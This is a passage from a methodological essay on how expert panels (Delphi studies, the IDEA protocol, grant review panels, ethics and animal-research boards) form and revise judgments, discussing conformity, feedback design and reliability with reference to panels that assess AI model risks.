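The median did not move. However much weight people give it, it stays where it was as long as nobody goes past it. If the right answer was 45%, the panel is as wrong as before but looks much more certain. A median can become more accurate only if people reconsider the question, overshoot the median or learn something.

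Reasons can give the assessors new information. Suppose the assessor at 70% points to a transcript that the others had skimmed, in which the model spots a mistake that a novice would have missed. After the others read it, the panel's estimates become 25, 30, 35, 40, 45, 50 and 65%. The interquartile range is now 30 to 50%, much wider than after two rounds of bare medians, but the median has doubled to 40%. A persuasive reason can also be wrong, but the other six can check this one against the transcript.

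### The conformity objection

RAND itself published the harshest attack on Delphi, Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974). Sackman argued that the method manufactures consensus by telling panellists the "correct" answer and then making it tiresome to disagree. Panellists know that the organiser will report the median as the group's best estimate. Anyone whose answer stays outside the middle half has to justify it, and by the third or fourth round even stubborn people may give in to spare everyone another questionnaire.

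Sackman's main analogy for Delphi was an experiment by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif. People sat in a dark room and watched a fixed point of light, which seems to drift because the eye has nothing to compare it with. Alone, they gave very different estimates of how far it moved. In groups of two or three, where they could hear each other's estimates, their answers converged within a few sessions. Their agreement was no evidence that the light had moved, since it was fixed. Delphi panels also tend to converge in three or four rounds, and Sackman thought they did so for the same reason.

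Sackman also doubted the value of experts' first answers. In a study of future home information services, the experts' first estimates of the average value of a cashless transaction ranged from one cent to $100. A 207-item questionnaire from Bell Canada took him 65 minutes to complete, or 19 seconds a question. He compared the results to inkblot responses.

If experts revise their estimates only to conform, Delphi should not make those estimates more accurate. Rowe and Wright tallied 16 studies that compared final Delphi estimates with first-round averages or with the averages of people who never interacted. Delphi did better in 12, though only five of those reported a clear significant gain and the other seven gave qualified support. Two studies found no real difference, and two found Delphi worse. Compared with ordinary meetings, Delphi did better in five cases and worse in one, with two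 ties and one result that depended on the task.

The comparison with meetings is the weaker part of this reply. Sackman had already objected to an experiment in which Delphi groups forecast economic indicators better than face-to-face groups did. The face-to-face groups had no chair and had to discuss each indicator for a fixed time, whether or not they were making progress. Rowe and Wright concede that laboratory studies usually simplify Delphi heavily and often use students.

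A bigger problem with comparing rounds is that it doesn't show whether feedback caused the improvement. Some researchers added a control group that answered the same questions again without feedback. In the studies that Rowe and Wright cite, feedback either made no difference or left people less accurate than the controls. This fits the arithmetic above. If a median improves after people have seen only the median, much of the improvement probably comes from reconsidering the questions.

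Whether accuracy improves also depends on expertise. In one study in the review, staff of a computing company and naval personnel estimated quantities from their own fields and from others. Their accuracy rose over the rounds on familiar questions and fell on unfamiliar ones. Moving towards the group seems to help when the people who know most keep their estimates, and a mixed panel has both more and less knowledgeable members on almost every question. The ethicist should probably move a good deal on whether a laboratory protocol would work, but it's less clear that the biologists should move because four non-biologists gave lower numbers.

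### Statistics or reasons

Rowe and Wright tested both kinds of feedback in 1996. Participants made forecasts, then forecast again after seeing the group's means and medians, other people's reasons without any averages, or no feedback. Those who saw reasons changed their forecasts least often, but their changes tended to be towards the truth, and their accuracy improved the most. The other two groups made larger changes, which did not tend to bring them closer to the truth.

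The paper explains this by distinguishing normative influence, where people change their answers because others think differently, from informational influence, where they change them because they have learned something. On this evidence, Sackman's objection largely holds for Delphi studies that circulate only statistics but is much weaker for those that circulate arguments.

Rowe and Wright recommend sending panellists both the median and the reasons, and collecting reasons from everyone, not just from those whose estimates fall outside the middle half. Two assessors may both say 20%, one because the transcripts looked clumsy and the other because the necessary materials are hard to buy. Under the classical procedure, the organiser would ask neither to explain, and so would miss that the panel's apparent agreement rests on two separate claims, either of which could be false.

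Showing experts each other's reasons without summary statistics may reduce agreement among them. *The effect of controlled opinion feedback on Delphi features* (Meijering and Tobi, 2016) reports an experiment inside a real Delphi study. One group of experts received reasons with summary statistics and the other received reasons alone. Experts in both groups changed their opinions to a similar degree, but in one half of the questionnaire, agreement fell among those who saw only reasons. More experts dropped out of the group that also saw statistics, which is a little surprising because, when asked later, the experts preferred to have both.

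A fall in agreement is not necessarily bad, because people who read good arguments on two sides may discover that the question is harder than they thought. But an organiser who judges a Delphi study by how much the answers converge will tend to choose statistical feedback, which, on the 1996 evidence, is less useful than reasons.

In a second randomised trial, *The effects of feeding back experts' own initial ratings in Delphi studies* (2018), Meijering and Tobi reminded only some experts of their own first ratings. Experts without the reminder changed their opinions more often and seemed to move further towards the group, as one would expect if people anchor on their first estimates. Agreement rose about equally in both groups.

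### Whose numbers a mixed panel sees

A single median can hide important differences between the groups on a mixed panel. Suppose that on the invented panel the three engineers gave 15, 20 and 20%, the risk analyst 10%, the ethicist 30%, and the two biologists 45 and 70%. If the feedback is only the median, 20%, nobody learns that the two biologists, the only members who have worked in a laboratory, gave much higher estimates. With three biologists and two engineers, the median might have been 30%. *The COMET Handbook*, a guide for researchers who use Delphi to choose what clinical trials should measure, also notes that pooled feedback conceals differences between groups and makes the result depend on how many people from each group took part.

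*Three nested randomized controlled trials of peer-only or multiple stakeholder group feedback* (Brookes, Macefield and colleagues, 2016) compared two kinds of feedback given to patients and health professionals. Both groups were choosing core sets, the minimum lists of outcomes that every trial of a treatment should measure or of facts that every patient should hear before surgery. They rated each item from 1 (not essential) to 9 (absolutely essential). Before the second round, the researchers showed all participants their own first ratings and randomly assigned them to see either their own group's average ratings or those of both groups, shown separately. An item stayed on a group's list if at least 70% of that group rated it 7 or higher and fewer than 15% rated it 3 or lower.

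The table gives the share of items that patients and professionals both chose to keep or both chose to drop.

| Core set | Saw own group only | Saw both groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Colorectal cancer surgery | 65% | 74% |
| Breast reconstruction | 82% | 94% |
| Oesophageal cancer surgery | 65% | 78% |

In all three trials, the two groups' average ratings were closer together when each group had seen the other's. Seeing the other group's ratings did not make people revise more, however. Participants changed about half their ratings whichever feedback they received, except the oesophageal professionals, who changed over three-quarters.

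The gaps between the groups were small. In the breast reconstruction trial, for instance, the average gap was 0.14 points on the nine-point scale among those who saw both groups and 0.31 among the rest. A shift of that size can still move an item across the 70% cut-off, so a small change in opinion can look like a large change in agreement. The oesophageal row needs extra caution because the participants who saw only their own group rated a shorter list of items.

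Some of the shifts look like deference. In the first colorectal round, patients rated passing blood 7 on average and professionals rated it 5. Of the patients who then saw only other patients' ratings, 79% rated it essential, compared with 55% of those who also saw the professionals' ratings. The professionals may know that the symptom is rarely serious after surgery, but patients have to live with it, and the feedback included no reasons to help them decide whether to defer.

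Other shifts went the opposite way. Professionals rated lymph node harvest (the number of nodes the surgeon removes) higher than patients did, giving it 8 rather than 7. Yet only 56% of the patients who saw the professionals' ratings later rated it essential, compared with 74% of those who did not. Simple conformity can't explain this difference, but chance might, since each group had just over 40 patients.

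These trials could measure agreement but not accuracy, because there is no correct list of outcomes, so their results apply to only part of an AI panel's work. They apply when assessors decide which harms matter, where seeing each group's view separately shows them what they disagree about. But whether a novice could finish a procedure has a right answer, and greater agreement between engineers and biologists is an improvement only if their estimates also move closer to it.

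Later trials have found less effect from varying the feedback. In *A randomised trial comparing three Delphi feedback strategies*, participants saw their own group's ratings, each group's ratings separately, or all ratings combined. The type of feedback made no clear difference to the number of outcomes they kept. Participants already agreed closely in the first round, so there was little disagreement for feedback to reduce. Brookes and colleagues had likewise found fewer effects on individual ratings in the breast reconstruction trial, where patients and professionals had agreed from the start.

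In *Optimising the Delphi survey method during core set development*, Chalmers, Coulman and colleagues (2026) tested whether extra feedback changed how specialists in obesity surgery rated 97 items for a patient registry. Half of the participants saw median ratings, and the other half also saw a list of the top five items in each section. The share of participants who rated those top items as critical rose by 3.2 percentage points with the list and 2.3 points without it, which is hardly a difference. Of the 272 people who started, only 123 answered in the second round.

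The scale was probably part of the problem. Participants could call as many items critical as they liked, and by the second round each group had prioritised roughly 70 of the 97. Some of the most popular items had started above 90%, so they had almost no room to rise, like scores on a saturated benchmark. A panel that rates twenty possible harms from 1 to 9 could easily end up with fifteen "critical" ones, and another round of medians would not help it rank them.

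### Discussing before estimating again

Written feedback is slow, and a short comment may not clear up a misunderstanding. Some procedures, such as the RAND/UCLA method for clinical panels, therefore have experts give private estimates, hold a discussion, and then estimate privately again. Discussion lets experts explain themselves better, but it gives more influence to whoever talks most. Rowe and Wright found that an early version of this approach, the nominal group technique, did better than Delphi in two studies and worse in one, with no notable difference in three.

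Researchers in Australia designed the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) to let experts explain their answers while limiting their influence on each other. The experts first look into the question and answer it privately. They then see each other's anonymous answers and discuss them with a facilitator. Finally, they each make a second private estimate, and the organiser combines these mathematically, often by simple averaging.

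For a quantity, each expert answers four questions in a fixed order. An organiser might ask, about 100 novices who attempt a harmless practice task with the model's help:

- What is the lowest plausible number who would finish it?
- What is the highest plausible number?
- What is your best estimate?
- How confident are you, in per cent, that the true number lies between your lowest and highest?

Asking for the limits first keeps the best estimate from becoming an anchor for them. The fourth answer lets the organiser put everyone's range on the same footing. If the best estimate is B, the lowest L, the highest H and the stated confidence C, the range at a standard confidence S runs from

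B − (B − L) × S/C to B + (H − B) × S/C

Suppose an assessor gives a lower limit of 10, an upper limit of 50, a best estimate of 20 and 60% confidence in the range. Rescaling to 80% confidence moves the lower limit to about 7 (20 − 10 × 80/60) and the upper limit to 60 (20 + 30 × 80/60). A colleague who gave the same limits with 80% confidence keeps the range of 10 to 50. Without rescaling, the two would look equally uncertain. The formula is a rough convention, and the organiser has to cut off any result below 0 or above 100.

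The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguity, and the facilitator doesn't push for agreement. One biologist may have taken "novice" to mean someone who has never held a pipette, while an engineer pictured a second-year biology student. If they gave estimates of 10 and 45, they were estimating different things, and averaging the two numbers wouldn't fix that. Once they agree on a meaning, they are still free to give different estimates.

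Hemming, Walshe and colleagues tested the protocol in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (2018). They randomly divided 76 people with varying expertise into eight groups, which estimated 14 future quantities and events on the Great Barrier Reef. Once the outcomes were known, the groups' pooled estimates were almost always better than individuals' estimates, and the second estimates were better than the first. All the groups followed the protocol, so the experiment does not separate the benefit of discussion from the benefit of making a second estimate. The answers to its questions also became known soon afterwards, which is rarely true of questions about catastrophic misuse.

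### 272 experts on AI risks

The largest recent use of Delphi on AI combined statistics and reasons. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination to dangerous capabilities. They recruited through direct invitations, referrals, professional networks and an open self-nomination form. Of the 826 people they invited directly or through referrals, 163 completed the survey. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications.

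The three rounds ran in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the experts (79%) finished all of them. For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that could occur in the following five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once for a future in which governments and companies carry on as they are ("business as usual") and once for a future with practical, cost-effective precautions. They also rated how vulnerable various groups and industries were, and who was responsible for acting.

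Between rounds, the experts saw histograms of everyone's answers and the anonymized written comments, with a summary of the comments at the top. In the example that Saeri and colleagues reproduce, an AI system wrote the summary. Some experts clearly read the comments, because they argued with them. One complained that others were ignoring users' role in producing toxic content, and wrote that users "aren't clueless victims".

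The paper does not report how far the estimates moved from round to round. The drop in average severity it reports, 0.36 to 0.53 points on the five-point scale, is a difference between the two futures. The survey form was pre-filled with each expert's earlier answers, so the old ratings were kept unless the expert changed them. Given Meijering and Tobi's result on reminders, this probably reduced conformity and may also have reduced useful rethinking.

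Under business as usual, the experts' mean probability of a catastrophic outcome was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With precautions, five stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With precautions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% |
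| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

The 10% line is less firm than it appears in the headline result. The estimate for false information, for example, was 12.8%, with a 95% interval of 8.9% to 18.1%, which includes 10%. Saeri and colleagues describe 10% as a reference level for comparing risks and note that small changes to the severity scale could move some risks across it.

That scale mixed numbers and descriptions in one question. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or caused something like the global collapse of democracy. These thresholds are very unequal. A loss of $100 billion is easy to imagine and add up, and the paper acknowledges that experts may have concentrated on the kind of harm that was easiest to quantify. One expert did this when writing about discrimination by AI systems, and doubted that precautions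 could keep losses under $20 billion a year, or $100 billion over five years. A probability of "catastrophe" for that risk may be mostly a forecast about money.

The answers became hard to use where the scale had no suitable entry. None of its ten areas of harm covered harm to AI systems themselves, so experts rating AI welfare had to adapt the human rights column, and several said their ratings reflected confusion about the question. The researchers left this risk out of their main charts and warned readers not to treat its low ratings as a sign that it was unimportant. They could do so only because they had collected written reasons, since the ratings alone would have made the experts look unconcerned.

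The researchers were more careful about numbers elsewhere. They described the precautions in a single sentence without specific figures, such as a share of national income, because a figure might have anchored the experts. As a result, different experts may have pictured different policies.

On vulnerability and responsibility, experts agreed most at the ends of the scale. The researchers counted a consensus when at least 90% of ratings fell within a point of the median and most experts had chosen the median itself. Of the items with a median rating of "extremely vulnerable", 81% met this test, compared with 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". Experts saw the users of AI and the wider public as the most vulnerable, and the developers of general-purpose models and governments as the most responsible. They still disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe after three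 rounds, so the feedback had not erased their differences on this question in the way Sackman feared.

His complaint about snap judgments is harder to dismiss. The experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, an average of about eight each. Each risk required 28 ratings of vulnerability and responsibility as well as the two severity forecasts, so a typical expert faced more than 200 ratings. Letting experts choose their risks also has drawbacks. Rowe and Wright found that people's ratings of their own expertise are often unrelated to their accuracy, and experts who choose to work on a risk may worry about it more than others do.

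Nobody can yet say whether the probabilities are too high. Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower ones, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but their threshold for catastrophe was about 800 million deaths rather than one million. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than experienced forecasters do. The answers also date from late 2025, before another year of rapid progress in AI.

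## Grant panels and ethics boards: what discussion does to a first judgment

Experts in a Delphi study usually don't meet, but most panels that award funding or grant permission do. Grant panels are the best place to see how discussion affects a judgment, because reviewers score applications before and after discussing them. At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's largest funder of medical research, three assigned reviewers each read an application, write a critique and give a preliminary score. The panel discusses only the better-scoring half of the applications. For each of these, the three reviewers announce and explain their scores, the whole panel discusses the application, and the three announce their final scores. Every member then scores it privately, including the many who have not read it closely, and the average becomes the panel's score.

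Real NIH meetings are confidential. Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *‘Your comments are meaner than your score’*, therefore recruited 42 experienced NIH reviewers, formed them into four panels and filmed them at work. The panels drew on the same pool of 25 real applications for cancer research and scored them from 1 (exceptional) to 9 (poor). The measure of agreement was Krippendorff's alpha:

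alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that. Researchers usually want an alpha of at least 0.67 before they draw even tentative conclusions.

| Scores compared | Agreement within a panel | Agreement between panels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assigned reviewers, before discussion | 0.09 | 0.23 |
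| Assigned reviewers, after discussion | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Whole panel, after discussion | 0.67 | −0.05 |

Discussion made members of the same panel agree much more, but it made different panels agree less. For example, three panels discussed an application that the researchers called "Amsel". Before discussion, the reviewers assigned to it on each panel gave similar average scores of 3.0, 2.3 and 2.3. Afterward, the panels' final scores were 50, 25.5 and 20.9 on the NIH's final scale, which runs from 10 to 90.

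On the 12 applications that at least two panels discussed, the average gap between the most and least favourable panel grew from 0.7 points before the meetings to 1.3 after. Pier and colleagues had expected the meetings to bring the panels closer together. With so few applications, chance could just about explain the increase.

There is also a simple statistical reason to expect panels to differ more after discussion. If reviewers make independent errors with a standard deviation of σ, the average of three reviewers has an error of σ/√3, or about 0.58σ, because the errors partly cancel. If two of them adopt the third's view, the panel's error returns to σ. Panels then differ from each other √3 (about 1.7) times as much as before, while each one looks unanimous. The observed gap grew by a factor of 1.8. The close match is probably luck, since the reviewers did not converge completely, but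 discussion can clearly remove the benefit of having several reviewers.

That benefit can be large. If one reviewer's score has a reliability of r (the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between applications), the average of k independent reviewers has a reliability of

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) cites single-reviewer reliabilities between 0.17 and 0.37. For one Norwegian funder, the reliability was 0.29. At that level, the combined scores of three reviewers have a reliability of 0.55 and those of seven have 0.74, just short of the 0.75 that researchers commonly call good. The seven assessors on the invented AI panel might reach a similar reliability, but only if the organiser collects their estimates before they start persuading each other.

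*Panel discussion does not improve reliability of peer review for medical research grant proposals* (Fogelholm, Leppinen and colleagues, 2012) reports a Finnish experiment with more applications. The researchers randomly divided 30 reviewers into two panels that assessed the same 65 proposals. Agreement between the panels' final scores, measured by a statistic similar to alpha, was 0.23. It was also 0.23 when the researchers ignored the discussion and averaged each panel's individual scores. Both figures have wide margins of error, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from discussion.

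Not all funders have this problem. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports that, in a European Union fellowship scheme, reviewers' separate assessments were close to each other and to the score they settled on together. Their meetings usually involved only three experts and one proposal at a time.

### What a 3 means

A reviewer's score depends on both their opinion of the application and their own idea of what each number means. *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018) compared scores with the written critiques behind them. Reviewers did not agree on the applications' quality or on how to turn a given number of strengths and weaknesses into a rating. According to *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018), each reviewer was fairly consistent, but one might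 give a 2 for five weaknesses and another a 4.

These results make reviewers look somewhat worse than they are. Every application in the pool eventually won NIH funding, either at once or after revision, so there were no really bad ones to agree about. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* found that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application was fundable 81–82% of the time for the poorer applications, but only 33–35% of the time for the best. Panels seem to be much better at rejecting weak proposals than at choosing between strong ones.

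Reviewers in the filmed meetings sometimes discussed the scale itself. Pier and colleagues counted 71 occasions, totalling about half an hour, when reviewers justified a score or challenged someone else's. One panellist told a colleague, "Your comments are meaner than your score." In another case, a reviewer moved from 5 to 3 after hearing a colleague list an application's strengths, and admitted to having been too harsh. Through remarks like these, each panel probably develops its own understanding of what a 3 means, which other panels do not share.

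Overall scores can also change without any change in the recorded reasons. NIH reviewers rate five separate criteria, such as significance and innovation, and give an overall score. Of the assigned reviewers who changed their overall score after discussion, only 43% also changed any criterion score, according to *NIH peer review*. The others may simply not have updated their criterion scores, but anyone who reads those scores later cannot see why the reviewers changed their minds.

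An AI panel can reduce the problem by defining its risk levels as carefully as it defines "novice". For instance, "high risk" could mean that at least 30 of 100 novices would finish a practice task.

### How often discussion changes the outcome

In real panels, most scores stay close to where they started. Martin, Kopstein and Janice (2010), in *An Analysis of Preliminary and Post-Discussion Priority Scores for Grant Applications*, followed 1,395 applications through NIH meetings, when the scale ran from 1.0 (best) to 5.0. Preliminary and final scores correlated at 0.78, and 80% of final scores fell within the range of each application's three preliminary scores. The rules encouraged this by requiring members who wanted to score more than half a point outside the assigned reviewers' range to say so openly.

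Even with a correlation of 0.78, the meeting matters a good deal for applications near the funding line. The table groups applications by preliminary score and shows how many ended up in a better or worse group.

| Preliminary score | Moved to a better group | Stayed | Moved to a worse group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.00–1.45 | n/a | 85% | 16% |
| 1.46–1.60 | 34% | 37% | 29% |
| 1.61–1.75 | 26% | 34% | 40% |
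| 1.76–3.00 | 13% | 87% | n/a |

In the two middle groups, where many reviewers thought the funding line fell, only about a third of applications stayed in the same group. Martin and colleagues estimate that discussion made a practical difference to about 13% of all the applications. Carpenter, Sullivan and colleagues (2015) reached a similar figure in *A retrospective analysis of the effect of discussion in teleconference and face-to-face scientific peer-review panels*. The average effect of discussion in their study was small, but at least 10% of applications crossed a possible funding line.

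Reviewers mostly like these discussions. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* (Gallo, Schmaling and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of 671 panel members. Of these, 88% called the discussions fair and balanced, and 79% thought they gave members who had not reviewed an application enough information to score it. One respondent, though, suspected that people "just decide which of the assigned reviewers they like more". Fewer than 10% of the scientists contacted answered the survey, so its percentages are only a rough guide.

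Private voting only partly protects members from this influence. At the UK's Medical Research Council, the members who introduce an application announce indicative scores after the discussion, and everyone then scores anonymously, according to UKRI's *Funding meetings*. Nobody has to defend an unpopular score, but everyone has just heard several numbers on the same scale they are about to use, which is when anchoring is strongest.

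Changing who is on a panel may matter more than letting the same members discuss the proposals. *Peer review of health research funding proposals*, a systematic review, describes a funder whose second phase of review included patients and other stakeholders as well as scientists. Only 13 of the top 25 proposals after this phase had been in the top 25 before it. There was no comparison group, so the patients may not have caused the change. The NIH evidence suggests that a second panel made up entirely of scientists might have changed the list too.

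### The pull of other reviewers' scores

A meeting mixes arguments, personalities and numbers, so it is hard to tell which of them moved a score. Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues, in *Social Influence among Experts*, isolated the effect of the numbers. Medical school faculty assessed research proposals online, and 247 of them then saw invented scores, presented as other reviewers' and randomly set higher or lower than their own. These reviewers changed their scores 47% of the time. In a control group that could revise without seeing any other scores, nobody did.

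Reviewers gave no clear preference to scores from their own discipline, which is encouraging for mixed panels. But women changed their scores 13% more often than men, and very highly cited researchers changed theirs 24% less often than others, although everyone was anonymous. If that happens on an AI panel, the most eminent member's first estimate will count for more in the final average, even if everyone has one vote. Changing one's mind is often sensible, as Teplitskiy said in Times Higher Education's *Reviewers change their mind after hearing from ‘peers’*, but it is a concern that equally expert people do it at different rates.

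Reviewers also responded more to lower outside scores than to higher ones. They lowered very good scores 64% of the time but raised very bad ones only 24% of the time. *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021) combined this experiment with a second one, covering 369 evaluators and 97 proposals in total. On scales of eight or nine points, evaluators cut their scores by 0.76 points after seeing lower ones and raised them by 0.45 after seeing higher ones, compared with evaluators who saw scores similar to their own.

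These two figures probably exaggerate the difference. Someone who has given the top score can only see lower scores, and someone who has given the bottom score can only see higher ones, so the comparison confuses the effect of the outside scores' direction with the effect of an extreme first score. Evaluators with middling first scores could see either, and they lowered their scores by 0.63 after seeing lower ones and raised them by 0.56 after seeing higher ones. The gap widened again, to 0.91 against 0.51, when Lane and colleagues compared each evaluator's own responses across several proposals. Criticism probably changes scores more than praise, but it is unclear by how much.

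Evaluators' written explanations suggest why. When they saw lower scores, 85% of their comments dealt with the merits of the proposal, compared with 74% when they saw higher scores and 62% when they saw similar ones. One evaluator gave a proposal a 5, saw that others had apparently given it 1 to 3, and lowered the score to 3, complaining that the applicants had not explained how they would control for a factor that affects gut bacteria. That flaw may well have been real, even though the other scores were fake. Seeing lower scores makes people look again for problems, and most proposals have some.

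Holding on to a bad score isn't necessarily a bias, because one reviewer who finds a fatal flaw has learned more than five who missed it. The problem in the experiment is that people changed their scores without knowing whether anyone had found such a flaw.

In these experiments, low scores were also the critical ones, so the results alone can't show whether low numbers or criticism had more influence. On the NIH's scale, though, a higher number was worse, and final scores were still worse than the worst preliminary score more often than they were better than the best (12.5% of the time against 7.3%). That suggests criticism had more influence, although the NIH figures have another possible cause. Only applications with good preliminary scores reach a meeting, and some of them owe those scores to lenient reviewers, so we would expect scores to worsen slightly. If criticism does have more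 influence, discussion on an AI safety panel would tend to raise risk estimates. Overestimating risk is a more forgivable error than underestimating it when the possible harm is severe.

### When the number comes from outside

The reviewers in these studies reacted to other people's opinions, but some panels in the UK's Research Excellence Framework (REF) also received citation data. The REF grades university research and helps decide how much public money each university gets. In 2014, its 36 subject panels graded about 191,000 publications and other outputs on a scale that went up to four stars, or "world-leading". Eleven of them, mostly in medicine and the natural sciences, were told how often other researchers had cited each paper and given the averages for its field and year.

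The rules required panels to base their grades on expert review. Panels could use citation counts only as additional evidence of academic significance, and could not hold a lack of citation data against a paper. They could not use journal impact factors, which measure how often a journal's papers are cited on average. Panel members described citation counts mostly as a secondary check, useful when two readers had given a paper different grades.

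*The Metric Tide* (Wilsdon and colleagues, 2015), an independent review of metrics in research assessment, examined whether metrics could replace the panels. It compared 15 indicators with the panels' grades for 149,670 individual outputs and found that none reproduced the grades well enough. Many outputs in the arts and humanities had no usable citation data. The review concluded that metrics should support expert judgment but not replace it.

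Traag and Waltman (2019) objected in *Systematic analysis of agreement between metrics and peer review in the UK REF* that this was the wrong comparison. Funding depends on a university's overall results in a subject, not on any single paper, and errors in individual grades partly cancel out across hundreds of papers. They added that a metric can't be expected to agree with peer review more closely than two rounds of peer review would agree with each other. They found fairly good agreement between metrics and peer review at the level of whole institutions in physics, clinical medicine and public health.

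The panels in those three subjects were all among the eleven that had seen citation data, so some of the agreement may exist because members followed the citation counts. To find out, the organisers would have had to withhold the data from a random half of the members.

The earlier comparison is more relevant to an AI panel. Deciding whether to release one model is like grading one paper, because errors can't cancel out as they do over hundreds of cases. A benchmark that tracks danger well across fifty models can still be badly wrong about the next one. The REF's rules are still a useful example, since they specified in advance what a number was evidence of and which numbers panels should ignore.

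### Boards without a common score

Ethics boards usually have no score to argue about. In the United States, an institutional review board decides whether a study on human subjects may go ahead, and federal rules define levels of risk in words. "Minimal risk", for example, means no more risk than people ordinarily face in daily life or routine examinations.

Shah, Whittle and colleagues (2004), in *How Do Institutional Review Boards Apply the Federal Risk and Benefit Standards for Pediatric Research?*, asked 188 board chairs to classify procedures on children. A single blood draw was the only procedure that a majority (81%) considered minimal risk. For an allergy skin test, 23% chose minimal risk, 43% a minor increase over minimal risk and 27% more than a minor increase. A local board generally can't approve a procedure in the last category unless it could benefit the child medically. The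 chairs also disagreed about what counts as a direct benefit, with 60% including extra psychological counselling and 10% including payment.

The chairs answered alone over the telephone, and a full board might have corrected some of them. *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (Green, Lowery and colleagues, 2006) describes how boards at 43 sites run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs handled the same low-risk study of health services. The study qualified for a quick (expedited) review, which ten sites gave it. Thirty-one required a full review, one exempted it from review, and one rejected it as too risky.

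Stark sat in on board meetings for *Behind Closed Doors* (2012) and found that members relied heavily on what she called local precedents. Faced with a new study, they recalled how they had handled a similar one and did the same. This saved time and made a board's decisions consistent, but two boards that had happened to start with different cases could go on reaching different decisions for years. Similarly, each group in the filmed NIH panels seems to have developed its own idea of what a score meant, but a standing board carries its idea over to the next meeting.

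AI assessment panels that meet regularly will presumably build up precedents too. If a panel cleared last year's model at a certain level of risk, members will find it hard to object to a slightly riskier successor. A written record of why the panel cleared the earlier model would at least let members check whether those reasons still apply.

### Scoring harm to animals

Committees that review animal experiments have argued for decades about whether to use scores. European Union law requires them to weigh the likely harm to the animals against the expected benefits but doesn't prescribe a formula.

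In *When to Experiment on Animals* (1986), Bateson proposed a cube whose three sides stood for the quality of the research, the likelihood of medical benefit and the amount of suffering. Experiments that cause a lot of suffering fall in the acceptable part of the cube only if the research is good and a benefit is likely. Porter, in *Ethical scores for animal experiments* (1992), proposed adding up marks for things such as the experiment's aim, the species, the pain involved and the number of animals. Adding makes proposals easy to compare but, as with any weighted sum, it lets good marks for animal care make up for severe pain, which Bateson's cube does not allow.

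Grimm, Olsson and Sandøe set out the case for scoring schemes and the case for open discussion in *Harm–benefit analysis – what is the added value?* (2019). Under a scoring scheme, applicants know in advance what counts, similar experiments get similar treatment, and outsiders can see how the committee reached its decision. Open discussion tends to do worse on all three. But a scoring scheme contains moral choices, such as how much pain a possible treatment is worth, and it is often unclear who made them or who is accountable for them. Committee members who only fill in scores never get to debate those choices. The authors thought the two approaches could be combined.

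Consistency is not one of the strengths of discussion. In *Reliability of Protocol Reviews for Animal Research*, Plous and Herzog (2001) had a second committee review each of 150 protocols that another committee had already assessed. The 50 committees in the study agreed with each other no more than expected by chance, even about painful procedures. A scoring scheme would probably have increased agreement, though two committees can also agree because they use the same bad formula.

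A panel can reasonably combine discussion with a formula by debating the weights once, in public, then applying them to each case and giving a written reason for any exception. This lets people see the moral argument, and it resembles the method that suits a single assessor, which is to use a formula with overrides that others can check.

### An ethics board for AI research

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review does not use scores. Ordinary review boards look at risks to study participants, so they mostly miss what an AI system might do to everybody else. *Ethics and society review* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) describes Stanford's alternative. Researchers who apply to a participating grant programme write a short statement of the risks their project poses to society and what they will do about them. Faculty members from different disciplines comment on the statement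 and discuss any concerns with the researchers. Researchers receive the money only when the process is complete.

In its first year, the board reviewed 41 proposals for a large AI grant programme, 35 of them for small "seed" grants. It asked for further work on ten of the seed projects and all six larger ones, and eventually let every project go ahead. Reviewers most often raised harm to minority groups, the need to involve a wider range of people in the research, dual use (the chance that others would use the work to cause harm) and unrepresentative data.

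In a follow-up survey, 58% of the researchers (95% interval 37% to 77%) said the process had influenced the design of their project, and all of them were willing to go through it again. The sample was small, and people whose funding depends on a board may be reluctant to criticize it. There was also no comparison group, so nobody knows which changes the researchers would have made anyway.

The board could work without a score because it rarely had to say no. Its members only had to find something to improve, and a comment is more useful than a number for that. A panel that has to decide whether an AI model is too dangerous to release needs a way to state how dangerous it is, in figures or in carefully defined words.

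### Error or a difference of values

Hesselberg and colleagues compare reviewers to a thermometer, which nobody should trust if two readings taken moments apart differ by 3°C, however good the explanation. But they also warn that reviewers who always agree may be too alike to notice one another's oversights. Defenders of local ethics boards go further and argue that disagreement between boards need not mean one of them has made a mistake, because communities can legitimately differ over how much risk is acceptable.

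Some of the disagreements in the 43-site study came from clear errors. The site that exempted the study broke federal rules, because the study didn't qualify for exemption. Two sites insisted on changes that increased the risk to participants, which no board would defend as a local value. The site that refused permission is harder to judge, because it may have cared more about a small risk or misread the study.

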